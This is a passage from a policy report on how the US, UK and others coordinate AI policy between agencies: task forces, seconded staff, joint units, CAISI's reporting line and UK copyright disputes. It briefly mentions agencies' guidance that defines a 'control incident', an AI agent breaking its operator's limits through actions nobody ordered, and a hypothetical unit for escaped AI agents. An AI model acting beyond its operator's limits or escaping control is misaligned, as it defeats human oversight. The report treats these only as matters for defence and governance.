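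The December meeting also produced a common message about encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed discoveries relevant to it, and the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in the same week the NSA urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards. The two statements are compatible, because replacing encryption takes years and the work has to start before the danger arrives. But a bank that read only one of them might do too little or panic, so it would be useful for a single coordinator to explain how they fit together.

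### Two camps and a missing agency

The SIF's harder task was to find a policy that a divided administration could accept. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described the two camps. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Sacks and Michael worried that oversight would slow model development, or that new regulation would protect the leading companies from competition.

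The two sides disagree partly about facts. Nobody knows how much a thirty-day review slows a developer, though the government could find out from the reviews it has already held at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also weigh security against speed differently, and only the president can settle that. Kupor said there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" and that the country needed to win, but officials who share that goal can still disagree about whether a review helps.

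The choice of leaders gave one camp an advantage. Michael is a vice chair and is building the incident reporting system, while Bessent is not among the four leaders. Wiles had influence over the result because the task force reported to her. Kupor thought one possible outcome was that AI regulation might be divided among several agencies. This would be easier to agree on than a single regulator, since every department could keep its own part, but the government would still have the coordination problem that the SIF was supposed to solve.

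CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, has had no visible part in the SIF. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said that the SIF could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA. A water company that finds an intruder in its network already has a contact at CISA. It may be reluctant to call a group led by the head of the spy agencies, who might want to watch the intruder for a while before anyone removes them.

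CISA was also in a weak position to claim a place. By November it had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than when Trump returned to office. It had only an acting director, and senators from both parties opposed the president's nominee, Palantir executive Mike LoSapio. The White House has since lifted hiring limits on the agency, which has added more than 200 people and expects to hire more than 400 others, MeriTalk reported, but those hires would not make up the whole loss. Even without a confirmed head, CISA could still send an expert to a working group, and the SIF could easily invite one.

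The Justice Department responded to the SIF by setting up its own task force, which it created by memorandum on 13 October and announced on 5 November. The associate attorney general and an associate deputy attorney general lead it, and its members come from the FBI, the National Security Division and other parts of the department. According to the National Law Review, it will be the department's main point of contact with the SIF, organise civil and criminal enforcement involving AI, stop investigations from interfering with one another, and recommend priorities. It will also write guidance on prosecutions and advise on legislation.

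A single point of contact should save time, because the SIF will not have to work out which of dozens of prosecutors' offices is investigating a company. But under the memorandum, prosecutors should also notify the department's task force, when it asks, before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle a case. They do not need its approval, but the National Law Review expects the notification process to slow investigations anyway and to give companies' lawyers another place to make their case. There is also a risk of improper pressure, because the SIF is negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic over the accord, and the officials it deals with at Justice may know which companies their colleagues are about to charge. The department could better protect prosecutors by publishing a rule on what its task force may tell the White House.

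### A chair who runs an agency

Clayton became director of national intelligence in August 2026 and oversees 18 agencies. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that his new role put him in charge of broad discussions on domestic technology and the economy. One objection is that he is not neutral, because the NSA, one of his agencies, has its own uses for models that find software flaws, and he is supposed to give a fair hearing to officials who want those flaws repaired. Marco Rubio's two jobs raise a similar problem.

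There is a good practical argument for the arrangement. A neutral aide with no agency would have had to start with borrowed staff and a 120-day deadline. Clayton already has analysts who can read classified evidence, a reason to see the president often, and a confirmed post from which he can call other agency heads as an equal. He therefore has the influence that I. M. Destler expected a neutral custodian to lack.

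Clayton also spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer, not an intelligence officer, so he may be less inclined to side with the intelligence agencies than a former head of the NSA would be. But his information about AI now comes largely from intelligence staff, who decide what goes in his morning briefing. A vice chair from CISA or Commerce would have done more to correct for this than Clayton's good intentions can, because the vice chair would have had the standing to contradict his staff in meetings.

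Curi expected Clayton to get the group to work together, much as he does with the intelligence agencies. Blair's defeat in 2009 suggests that his success depends on whether the White House supports him when a cabinet secretary refuses to cooperate. A secretary who loses an argument in the SIF can still appeal to Trump, and the group's recommendations take effect only if Trump accepts them.

### The removal of the cyber director

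Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to give the president a principal adviser on cyber security policy and strategy. The director coordinates policy across the government, while CISA works directly with agencies on their defences. The director's role has always overlapped with that of the senior cyber official on the National Security Council's staff, as Dark Reading explained in *President Trump to Nominate Former RNC Official as National Cyber Director*.

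Sean Cairncross was the third national cyber director to win Senate confirmation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump to Nominate Sean Cairncross as Next National Cyber Director* (2025). He had been a senior official of the Republican National Committee and had no formal background in cyber security. He took office in August 2025 and became far more powerful than his job description suggests. He helped lead the response to Mythos, carried out the June order on testing and reportedly halted CAISI's publications.

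In November 2026 a series of outages hit banks, airlines, Microsoft, Apple and the national air traffic control system. Officials said there was no evidence of a coordinated cyberattack, and Clayton told lawmakers the causes appeared to be unrelated technical problems and system upgrades. Patches for flaws that AI had found caused some of the trouble, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times. On 19 November administration officials said Cairncross was leaving.

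The National's *US cyber director who called Iran a 'perpetual bad cyber actor' departs* (2026) called Cairncross's departure a resignation, while Reuters reported that Trump had fired him, according to Hindustan Times' *Kirsten Davies set to replace Sean Cairncross as national cyber director*. Trump largely settled the question at a press conference the next day, when he said Cairncross had gone because he didn't think Cairncross was good enough, as Mediafax reported in *Nu era suficient de bun*.

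A person familiar with the change told the Journal that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. That does not explain the timing, since senators had questioned him about his credentials before they confirmed him. The outages had put the White House under pressure to act, and Stephen Miller had recently replaced Wiles as chief of staff. The same person said that removing Cairncross was one of Miller's first tasks. Cairncross had at times clashed with colleagues and technology companies over how to increase oversight of AI, but none of these reports gave those clashes as the reason for his removal.

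Trump first named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer and a former security chief at Unilever, as acting national cyber director, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*. He then decided to nominate her for the permanent post. A White House official explained that she could not serve as acting director while awaiting Senate confirmation. Federal law generally prevents a nominee from temporarily filling the same vacancy. So Clayton became acting director, with Davies as his senior adviser, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

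Clayton gained a third role because of a rule about nominations. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) quoted his promise of a "seamless transition" to Davies. In *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026), a former CISA official said the change could concentrate more authority in the White House. A senior administration official replied that Clayton meant to serve only until the Senate confirmed Davies and that his work already overlapped with cyber security.

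The overlap makes some decisions easier but removes a check from others. The June order requires the NSA's director to consult the national cyber director about which models the order covers, and for now the national cyber director is also the official who oversees the NSA. The working group on the accord has a similar problem. If the cyber director's place on it passed to the next holder of the office, Clayton now holds both posts that were supposed to lead the group.

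Congress had a similar concern in 2004, when it barred the director of national intelligence from also heading the CIA or any other intelligence agency. The ban does not cover the cyber director's office because it is not an intelligence agency.

"Temporary" could also mean several months. News of Cairncross's nomination came out in February 2025, and he took office that August. If Davies waits as long, Clayton will run the cyber office until about May 2027, three months after the SIF's recommendations are due.

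### When the people change

In 2026, much of the authority over frontier AI belonged to individuals rather than their offices. The plan to have three CAISI officials report to Cairncross and Kratsios now has to name someone else, and Davies or Clayton may not want the job. The SIF's formal reporting line stayed the same when Miller replaced Wiles as chief of staff, but the task force lost someone who had argued for oversight.

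The cyber director's office may also change. The White House plans to move cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, but it is unclear whether those teams include the cyber director's staff. If they do, Rubio, as national security adviser, would gain influence over people whom Clayton temporarily leads, and Davies could have few employees when she arrives. If they don't, the White House will still have two sets of cyber officials, as it has since 2021.

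A president cannot abolish the cyber director's office on his own, because Congress created it. He can let it shrink, as has happened since 2025, or leave it without a permanent head. It had no confirmed director for about seven months between Harry Coker's departure in January 2025 and Cairncross's arrival. Each new director has to learn which agencies keep their promises, and the agencies have to learn whether the director can enforce those promises. A former senior cyber official complained to Sabin that constant turnover had left the country with no cyber leadership team at all, which is an exaggeration.

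The SIF has even less protection because it rests on Trump's announcement and a charter. He could dissolve it on 13 February 2027 or let it stop meeting. Some of its work might survive, since companies will have hired auditors and the Justice Department will have its own task force. But a later president would not have to follow the SIF's recommendations, and a company could argue that it made its promises to an administration no longer in office.

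A statute would offer more, because Congress could require reports, fund a staff and summon the person in charge. But a statute could not have saved Cairncross or protected the arms control agency from Nixon. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI by early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft SAFE AI Act from a group of House members. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Schiff's bill would require approval before any release.

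Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, a few weeks before the SIF delivers its report, but Trump could veto a bill he disliked. A regulator of this kind would also settle only part of the disagreement between agencies. It could stop a release, which none of the six czars in the table could do alone, but it would be part of Commerce, and the NSA and the Treasury would still want a say in its decisions.

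## Seconded staff and joint units

Most coordinators have to borrow staff as seconded officials, or detailees, who still belong to their home agencies. Governments can also put people from several agencies in a joint unit, a standing office that does the work itself. Its members may still disagree about policy, but they share files and a boss, so they can often settle the facts before anyone writes a position paper.

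### How a secondment works

Suppose the government in the invented case sets up a unit to test new models, and the signals intelligence agency lends it a specialist for two years. They sign an agreement covering the dates, her duties and the funding. The agency usually keeps paying her salary, and the unit may repay some or all of it. The unit's head decides what she works on each day.

Her appraisal is more awkward, because the unit's head knows her work best but the signals agency decides whether to promote her. Usually the unit reports on her work and her managers at the agency turn the report into a rating, though they may care more about what she did for the agency.

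A secondee's security clearance normally goes with her, but she can see a given secret only if her job requires it. She may know about software flaws that she can't mention to the person at the next desk. She will also read developers' confidential test results, which her old colleagues would like to see. The secondment agreement therefore has to specify what she may tell each side about the other.

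Someone seconded from the signals agency usually can't commit it to anything, because the agency lent her to do a job, not to speak on its behalf. If the unit's head asks whether the agency would accept early release for the banks, she can only guess, and the commerce ministry may later treat her guess as a promise. A unit that needs commitments should ask each agency for someone who can speak for it, as Stephen Hadley did for the Pentagon in the Ungroup, and should get that authority in writing.

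### American rules on borrowed staff

A US department can lend staff among its own offices for up to 120 days by written order, and can renew the order. Loans between departments often rely on the Economy Act, which makes the borrower pay the actual cost. In 1985 the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, ruled that agencies generally may not lend people free of charge. Congress gives each agency money for its own work, and free staff would let the borrower do more than Congress had paid for. The ruling made exceptions for work that also serves the lender's purposes and for loans that cost very little. Lending a CISA analyst to test a model's hacking skills for another agency could probably qualify under the first exception, since CISA has to defend networks against such models.

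Agencies may lend staff on more generous terms to the White House Office, the vice president's office and three other named offices, which generally have to start reimbursing agencies for salaries only after 180 days in a fiscal year. These terms don't cover the National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy or the national cyber director's office, so loans to those bodies depend on other laws.

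When agencies lend officials for free, a president's staff can grow without a larger budget. These loans are also easy to end, and in early 2025 the White House sidelined many of the officials on loan to the National Security Council. They were still employed by their home agencies, but the council lost people who knew its work.

### Divided loyalty and joint duty

A seconded official who annoys the home agency may suffer for it after returning. If the signals specialist helps the unit conclude that software makers should be told about a flaw her agency values, the agency may give her a dull job next. Even officials who offend nobody can miss promotions because the managers who decide them have forgotten who they are. Agencies know this, and may lend the staff they can most easily spare.

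The host agency has the opposite worry, that a borrowed official still works for someone else. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, placed one of her advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the office of the inspector general who oversees the intelligence agencies. The office was then investigating a group chat about military strikes in Yemen that had included Gabbard. An official told The Washington Post that Kirk still reported to her, according to The New Republic's *Tulsi Gabbard Installs Own Adviser in Agency Tasked With Watching Her*. The article is openly hostile to Gabbard, and its claim about Kirk's reporting line rests on one unnamed person. But Representative Stephen Lynch's demand for a list of everyone to whom Kirk reported was sensible, because an inspector's staff can't speak freely in front of a colleague if they don't know who his boss is.

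Governments have tried to protect borrowed staff by promising that they will not be penalized for their time away, as Congress did in 1961 for officials lent to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Such promises are hard to enforce because a promotion board can give another reason for passing someone over.

Congress tried a stronger remedy in the Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986. Ambitious military officers had often avoided joint posts, which involve working with the other services, and the Act gave them a reason to apply. Officers now generally need to complete a joint assignment before they can become generals or admirals. The Act also set targets for officers in joint posts to be promoted about as often as those at their own service's headquarters. In 2004 Congress ordered something similar for the intelligence agencies, where civilians now generally need a joint assignment, usually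 of at least a year, before reaching senior executive rank.

Joint duty mainly changes who applies. It does less to make officials less dependent on their home agencies, which still decide most promotions, and some officials will look for the shortest or most comfortable assignment that counts. No equally strong rule covers Commerce or the Treasury, so an NSA analyst may gain more from two years in a joint testing unit than a NIST scientist would from two years at the NSA.

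### The Active Measures Working Group

In 1983 a pro-Soviet newspaper in India claimed that the US military had created the AIDS virus as a weapon. Soviet media later spread the story, and by 1987 it had appeared in more than 80 countries. A part-time committee, the Active Measures Working Group, handled most of the American response. "Active measures" was the Soviet secret service's term for influence operations such as forgeries and planted stories.

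*Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012) describes how the group worked. The State Department set it up in 1981 and chaired it. The other members came from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department and the U.S. Information Agency, which ran American public information abroad. They kept their ordinary jobs and met about once a week at the busiest times. The group had no budget of its own, and two members stuffed its first publication into envelopes by hand. It could not give agencies orders.

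Dennis Kux, the first chair, limited the group to lies it could disprove with publishable evidence. American posts abroad reported suspicious stories, the members analysed them, and the group published its findings. Some members wanted much wider political warfare against the Soviet Union, while diplomats worried about embarrassing allies. Because the task was narrow, they could work together without settling that argument.

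Members remained tied to their home agencies. Officials at the CIA and FBI, typically assistant directors, decided in advance what their people could share. One official with a lower clearance sometimes had to leave the room. Some State Department offices sent people mainly to monitor the group, whose members called their opponents the "Black Knights."

Kathleen Bailey, who chaired the group in its most productive years, couldn't give orders to anyone outside her own office. She made a point of getting to know her members' supervisors, and told the CIA and FBI how much she valued their people. This was an easy way to address the appraisal problem, because the supervisors who rated her members now heard about work they would otherwise have missed.

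In October 1987 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev complained angrily to Secretary of State George Shultz about the group's latest report, which Shultz had not read. Three days later the Soviet Union promised to disavow the AIDS story.

Schoen and Lamb judged the group against three levels of cooperation between agencies: avoiding work at cross-purposes, adjusting their work to suit one another, and putting a shared mission above their own interests. They explained the results using ten factors from research on teams, such as purpose, authority, rewards and leadership. The group did unusually well for a committee of its kind, but staff from one agency drafted most of its products, and most members put their own agency first when its interests and the group's could not be reconciled.

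The study drew on government records, earlier books, and interviews with members and observers. It concentrated on Bailey's period partly because nearly all the main members from those years were available for interviews. Those who had enjoyed the work may have remembered it as smoother than it was. The evidence for the group's effect on Moscow is also uneven. Gorbachev's complaint shows that the report bothered him, but he had other reasons to want better relations with Washington. The study also claims that the group's work helped bankrupt the Soviet Union, which is hard to believe.

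Political support kept the arrangement going. Members knew that senior Reagan appointees liked their work, and one participant recalled a general belief that open opponents would get "career counseling phone calls". The support did not last, and a secretary of state later moved to stop the group's output. Congress gave the task to another agency.

### Joint Interagency Task Force South

A task force in Key West, Florida, brings agencies together full time to catch drug smugglers at sea. Munsing and Lamb (2011), in *Joint Interagency Task Force–South*, describe several earlier attempts to get agencies to work together. In 1982 a task force under Vice President George H. W. Bush put pressure on smugglers in South Florida, who moved their routes elsewhere. A national body followed in 1983, with the State, Defense, Justice and other departments on its board, but it dissolved as agencies went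 back to working alone. In 1987 the government made Customs the lead agency for the land borders, the Coast Guard for the sea, and both for the air, but this did little to stop rivalry and duplicated work.

The unit began in 1989 as a military task force, became an interagency one in 1994 and took its current name in 2003, according to Diálogo Américas' *JIATF South*. When Munsing and Lamb wrote about it, it included the military services, nine agencies and 11 partner countries. A later director counted 16 American agencies and 20 countries.

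In a typical case, the Drug Enforcement Administration supplies a tip. A Customs or Coast Guard aircraft finds the suspect vessel and follows it until the task force can send a ship, often a Navy ship with a Coast Guard boarding team. When the ship arrives, the task force hands control to the Coast Guard, which gets the permission it needs from the country where the vessel is registered and searches for drugs. The State and Justice departments then work out with that country who will prosecute.

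The handover matters because American law bars the armed forces from making civilian arrests. The Navy can supply the ship and the Coast Guard can supply the legal power to make arrests, so neither has to surrender its authority to the unit. They agree in advance on who takes over at each stage, and they carry out the handover many times a year.

In 2009 the task force coordinated the disruption of about 220 metric tons of cocaine, while the rest of the US government accounted for 40. Its share was

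220 / (220 + 40) = 85 per cent.

"Disruption" includes cocaine that smugglers threw overboard. The figure measures how well the task force intercepted drugs, and Munsing and Lamb set aside whether interception is good drug policy. The comparison also makes the task force look somewhat better than it should, because the task force works on major smuggling routes with military ships and aircraft that a police force on land doesn't have.

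To explain the task force's success, the study applied the same ten factors that Lamb later used with Schoen and drew on interviews with people who had worked there. Its dedication thanks the staff for having "shown the Nation a better way", so the study was sympathetic to the unit. The unit's leaders also think highly of it. In Diálogo Américas' *JIATF South Gold Standard for Interagency Cooperation*, the director, Rear Admiral Mark Fedor, listed protecting the unit's "well-earned reputation" as the first of five priorities. The magazine belongs to U.S. Southern Command, which the task force supports.

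The failure of earlier attempts is better evidence for the permanent unit than the praise it has received. The smugglers and agencies involved stayed roughly the same throughout, and cooperation improved after the government gave the work to a permanent unit with its own headquarters. But the unit also had more military help than the early attempts, so its design can't explain all of the improvement.

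Munsing and Lamb think other parts of government could copy the Key West task force, where every agency wants the cocaine stopped. A unit that handled escaped AI agents might be a good candidate, because every agency wants them stopped too. Model testing would be harder, because the NSA may want to keep a flaw that CISA wants repaired.

### The National Counterterrorism Center

After the attacks of September 2001, investigators found that American agencies had held pieces of information about the hijackers but had not put them together. Congress wrote the National Counterterrorism Center into law in 2004. The center puts analysts from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department and other agencies in one organisation, alongside permanent staff, and gives them access to many agencies' databases. It also keeps the government's central list of known and suspected international terrorists.

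The director answers to the director of national intelligence on intelligence matters and to the president on plans for joint counterterrorism operations. The centre can assign agencies tasks in those plans, but the law forbids it to direct the operations themselves. So if an agency neglects its task, its own department or the White House has to deal with it.

The centre failed to detect the plot of a Nigerian man, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit on 25 December 2009. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria the month before. The centre had put the son's name in its database, but he was not on the no-fly list. A Senate intelligence committee review found 14 points of failure across several agencies and concluded that the centre was not adequately organised for its missions. Analysts had access to much of the relevant information, but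 no one had clear responsibility for following up every lead.

The committee examined one near-disaster, and investigators who already know the attacker's name can connect the clues more easily than analysts could at the time. A separate 2010 study by the Project on National Security Reform, based partly on interviews with officials, found that the authority of the centre's planning staff was unclear and overlapped with that of the departments. Neither inquiry could measure how many attacks the centre had prevented, so they are more useful for judging its weaknesses than its overall worth.

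A joint AI unit could easily repeat the mistake of 2009. The signals agency, the cyber defence agency and the developer might each report one odd result from the same model. Even if every analyst in the unit can see all three results, someone still needs to be responsible for working out what they mean together.

### Two British joint units

Britain's strategic defence review of 2015 announced several joint units, including one for export controls and another for counter-proliferation and arms control.

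The Export Control Joint Unit combines officials from the Department for Business and Trade, the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. A company sends it one application. Foreign Office staff advise on matters such as human rights and the risk that equipment will worsen a conflict, while defence staff consider the danger to British and allied forces. Disputes that officials can't resolve go to ministers, and the business and trade secretary, who is legally responsible for the licence, makes the final decision. The unit has no equivalent of the American committees' votes and ninety-day timetable.

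In early 2016, shortly before the unit began work, the official who ran export licensing told the business secretary, Sajid Javid, that his gut feeling was to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia because of its bombing in Yemen. The Foreign Office advised that sales could continue, and Javid let them. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted unlawfully, because it had not tried to decide whether earlier air strikes had broken the laws of war. Ministers had settled the disagreement without establishing one of the main facts behind it, and moving the officials into a joint unit had not corrected this omission.

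Britain's Counter-Proliferation and Arms Control Centre is based in the Ministry of Defence. Its staff come from that ministry, the Foreign Office, and the departments responsible for trade and energy. They work on treaties and on stopping the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The energy department takes part because it helps carry out some of the country's treaty obligations, including those on civil nuclear material and chemicals.

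No single minister is responsible for everything the centre covers. If the Foreign Office wants a treaty concession that the Ministry of Defence opposes, officials consult their own ministers, who negotiate or take the matter to cabinet committees. The centre can give those ministers one agreed account of what the concession would mean, which was also the purpose of Kissinger's Verification Panel. There is little public evidence of how often the ministers still disagree.

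### Spies and outside specialists at UK AISI

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but some of its senior staff hold or have held other government roles. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as Transformer reported. The institute has hired heavily from AI companies too. Leung once worked at OpenAI, and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

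Most of these people were hired rather than seconded, so their old employers don't write their appraisals, but they still know whom to contact there. A former GCHQ official can judge which test results would alarm the intelligence agencies, and a former OpenAI researcher knows how a developer might make a model look safer than it is. Either may also still hold a former employer's assumptions, and a researcher who hopes to return to a company has some reason not to offend it. The White House was less willing to take that risk with Collin Burns at CAISI.

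Leung's two jobs give the institute a direct route to the prime minister, but they could also make it harder for her to publicise a finding that reflected badly on his policy. According to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart, although neither has regulatory powers. Transformer cites the institute's work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The institute also has much more money and staff than its counterpart, so personal connections alone can't explain its influence. Developers have published some of the weaknesses it found, which at least gives outsiders a way to check its work.

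### CAISSI and the White House

According to CNA, a White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department led to the October plan to move three senior CAISI officials under Kratsios and Cairncross.

The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Two anonymous former government officials said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article did not name. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Still, the former officials' account fits the October plan, which came from serving officials.

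There is a reasonable case for the change. The centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. Staff who talk to the president's advisers every week can explain a result before the advisers decide. Some people told AP that the centre might gain prominence and perhaps money, which it needs.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please technology companies. The critics in the article did not raise the opposite danger, that a White House that wanted to restrict a company could press for an alarming result. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objected more broadly that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

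CAISSI's publications offer some mixed evidence. Reports of a halt to its assessments began in June, months before this arrangement, so the new reporting line can't have caused it. The centre was also still publishing on 16 October, when it released advice on AI incidents with CISA and an NSA centre, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. The advice defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent breaks its operator's limits through significant actions that nobody told it to take. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricks the agent into doing the same thing. A shared definition is useful to three agencies that may have to respond to the same event, and they wrote it without merging their staff. But general advice to companies is much less sensitive than a report that a particular American model failed its tests.

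The informality is a problem in itself. A proper secondment would have dates, a job description and a named supervisor. Here the Commerce Department presumably still pays the officials and writes their appraisals, while somebody at the White House tells them what to do. If the three do move and Commerce keeps paying them, the centre will also feel the cost. Assuming each costs $250,000 a year, the bill would be

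3 × 250,000 / 10,000,000 = 7.5 per cent

of the $10 million it regularly gets each year, and it would lose three of its most experienced people.

Cairncross's removal in November made the reporting line even less certain. If Clayton took over Cairncross's part of the plan as acting cyber director, staff from a civilian testing body would be working for the head of the intelligence agencies.

A short written agreement could preserve most of the benefit. It could let the White House request urgent tests and hear the results first, while NIST kept the final say on the findings and any official could file a dissent. The administration has not published such an agreement.

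## How the United Kingdom, the European Union and China reach one position

British ministers must publicly defend one position whatever they argued in private, while American cabinet secretaries can disagree in public for months if the president lets them. In the European Union, a new law needs the agreement of institutions that cannot overrule one another. In China, the ministries answer to Communist Party bodies that meet in secret. The United Kingdom, the European Union and China have each had an internal dispute over AI in recent years, and the British one is unresolved.

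### Clearing a policy by letter in Britain

Under the convention of collective responsibility, a British minister who loses an argument has to support the result in public or resign. Ministers therefore want a say before the government commits itself. The full cabinet has no time to discuss everything, so smaller committees of ministers make many of the decisions. Those decisions bind the whole government, according to the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees*. Prime ministers can create and abolish the committees at will and choose their members, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank.

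Some interested ministers have no permanent seat. In May 2026 the members of the committee for digital matters and technology were the prime minister, the finance minister, the prime minister's chief secretary and the technology secretary. The culture secretary could attend only by invitation, according to the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership*.

Ministers can also agree a policy by letter, which officials call a write-round. In the invented case of the model that finds software flaws, the business minister might write to colleagues proposing 45 days of early access for banks and hospitals. A minister who disagreed would write to the chair of the relevant committee explaining why. The chair could then look for a compromise, call a meeting or take the matter to the prime minister.

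PoliticsHome's *Whitehall Decision-Making Procedure Could Be Overhauled To Stop Delays* reported in 2025 that officials often found the write-round a needless hurdle. Departments had usually settled contentious points before anyone sent the letter, and the process could then add several weeks. Steve Baker, a former Conservative minister, called it the "bane of every minister's life" but thought that without it, ministers would be surprised by decisions affecting their own work. Charlotte Pickles of the think tank Re:State suggested time limits, with a late reply counting as consent. American export licensing rules already treat a department's silence as consent.

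Outsiders can't easily tell how long write-rounds take. When an MP asked in 2025 for the average number of days, the government refused to give one because it keeps ministers' decisions private, including those made by correspondence (Parallel Parliament's *Prime Minister* (2025)). A year later, the Cabinet Office said it was speeding up the process for collective agreement (Parallel Parliament's *Collective Responsibility* (2026)).

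The secrecy can leave Parliament unsure whether a policy is even under discussion. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, about AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied that he had not sent cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the week before, but had written an article for The Times, which he enclosed.

### Copyright and AI training

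AI developers train their models on huge amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. In December 2024 the British government asked the public to comment on four options: leave the law alone, require a licence for all training on copyright works, let developers use those works freely, or let them use any work whose owner had not opted out. It said it preferred the last option.

Two ministries had most at stake. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, while the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) dealt with the musicians, writers and film-makers whose work the companies were using. DSIT had an advantage because its Intellectual Property Office led the policy work. In public the two departments took the same position, writing jointly in March 2025 that nobody had made a final decision and that they wanted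 both sectors to thrive. The government has published no paper showing what each department argued for, so readers have to infer their disagreement largely from their responsibilities and the groups that lobbied them.

Of the 10,112 people and organisations that used the online survey, 88 per cent wanted licences in all cases and 3 per cent wanted the opt-out, which was the preferred option, according to News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026). Respondents chose to take part, and there are far more writers and musicians than AI companies, so these figures are a poor guide to public opinion, though they showed ministers how much opposition to expect.

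The House of Lords then repeatedly sent the government's data bill back with amendments on copyright and AI. The two Houses ended the standoff with a compromise under which the government would publish a report and an economic assessment of all four options by 18 March 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) noted that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 legally required the government to publish both documents. Peers had given the ministries a deadline for analysis, which cabinet procedure had not done, but the Act did not oblige ministers to choose an option.

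The technology and culture secretaries chaired the first expert working groups together, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025). In December 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, described the policy to Parliament in terms that either department could have used, saying it must "drive innovation and growth for sectors across the economy, including the creative industries" (UK Parliament's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Progress Update* (2025)).

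In the March report, the government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option and did not choose another. It formally ruled out only a broad exception with no opt-out, and left open some other kind of exemption, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. In May it told a Lords committee that it had no current plans to change copyright law (Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* (2026)).

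Leaving the law unchanged gives each side part of what it wants. The government's report concluded that developers who train models in Britain without permission probably infringe copyright at several stages. But large developers tend to train elsewhere, and it is uncertain whether bringing the finished model into Britain breaks the law. The Court of Appeal may settle that question in a case between Getty Images and Stability AI, though probably not before 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026). Until then, creators keep a right that they can rarely use against the largest companies, and those companies have little reason to move their training to Britain.

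Indecision is itself harmful, too. Clementine Collett of Cambridge University interviewed 19 representatives of creative industry bodies, and many of those she consulted thought that uncertainty about the law had "stunted" the market for licences. They have an interest in saying so, but it is plausible that a developer will put off paying for something that the government may soon let it have for free.

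### One ministry fewer

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, closed DSIT and sacked Kendall. Lisa Nandy stayed as culture secretary, and her department gained digital policy (Bristol Creative Industries, *Andy Burnham’s new Cabinet*, 2026). AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, and much of the rest went to an enlarged business department (*Machinery of Government changes*). The government's fact sheet on the changes did not mention copyright.

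One side of the old argument no longer had a department, but the argument continued and now involved more ministers. Narayan became minister for AI, in a post split between the Cabinet Office and the business department (*Ministerial appointments July 2026* (2026)). Intellectual property had no confirmed minister until late August, when Chris McDonald took it on. Ian Murray, under Nandy, spoke for the creative industries. The Institute for Government called the break-up of DSIT a mistake that would make coordination harder, and urged Burnham to demand clearer responsibilities.

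In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, asked Murray which minister and department were now in charge of AI and copyright. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked about work the previous government had promised, including a consultation on digital copies of people's voices and faces, due that summer, and a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content. The new government's most definite commitment, made in its August reply to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, was to look at best practice on disclosing training data, though creators had asked for a legal duty.

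At the start of December the government had still not ruled out an exception for commercial AI training. Burnham could settle this by choosing an option and telling his ministers to support it, but he has been busy with other parts of AI policy. In November, after a cyberattack on the welfare department and a letter from officials at the AI Security Institute, he promised to "take personal charge" of defending Britain against AI's risks (Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026).

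### Inside the European Commission

The European Commission proposes nearly all EU laws. Its political leaders are 27 commissioners, one from each member state, known together as the College. They oversee departments called directorates-general, which disagree about AI much as national ministries do.

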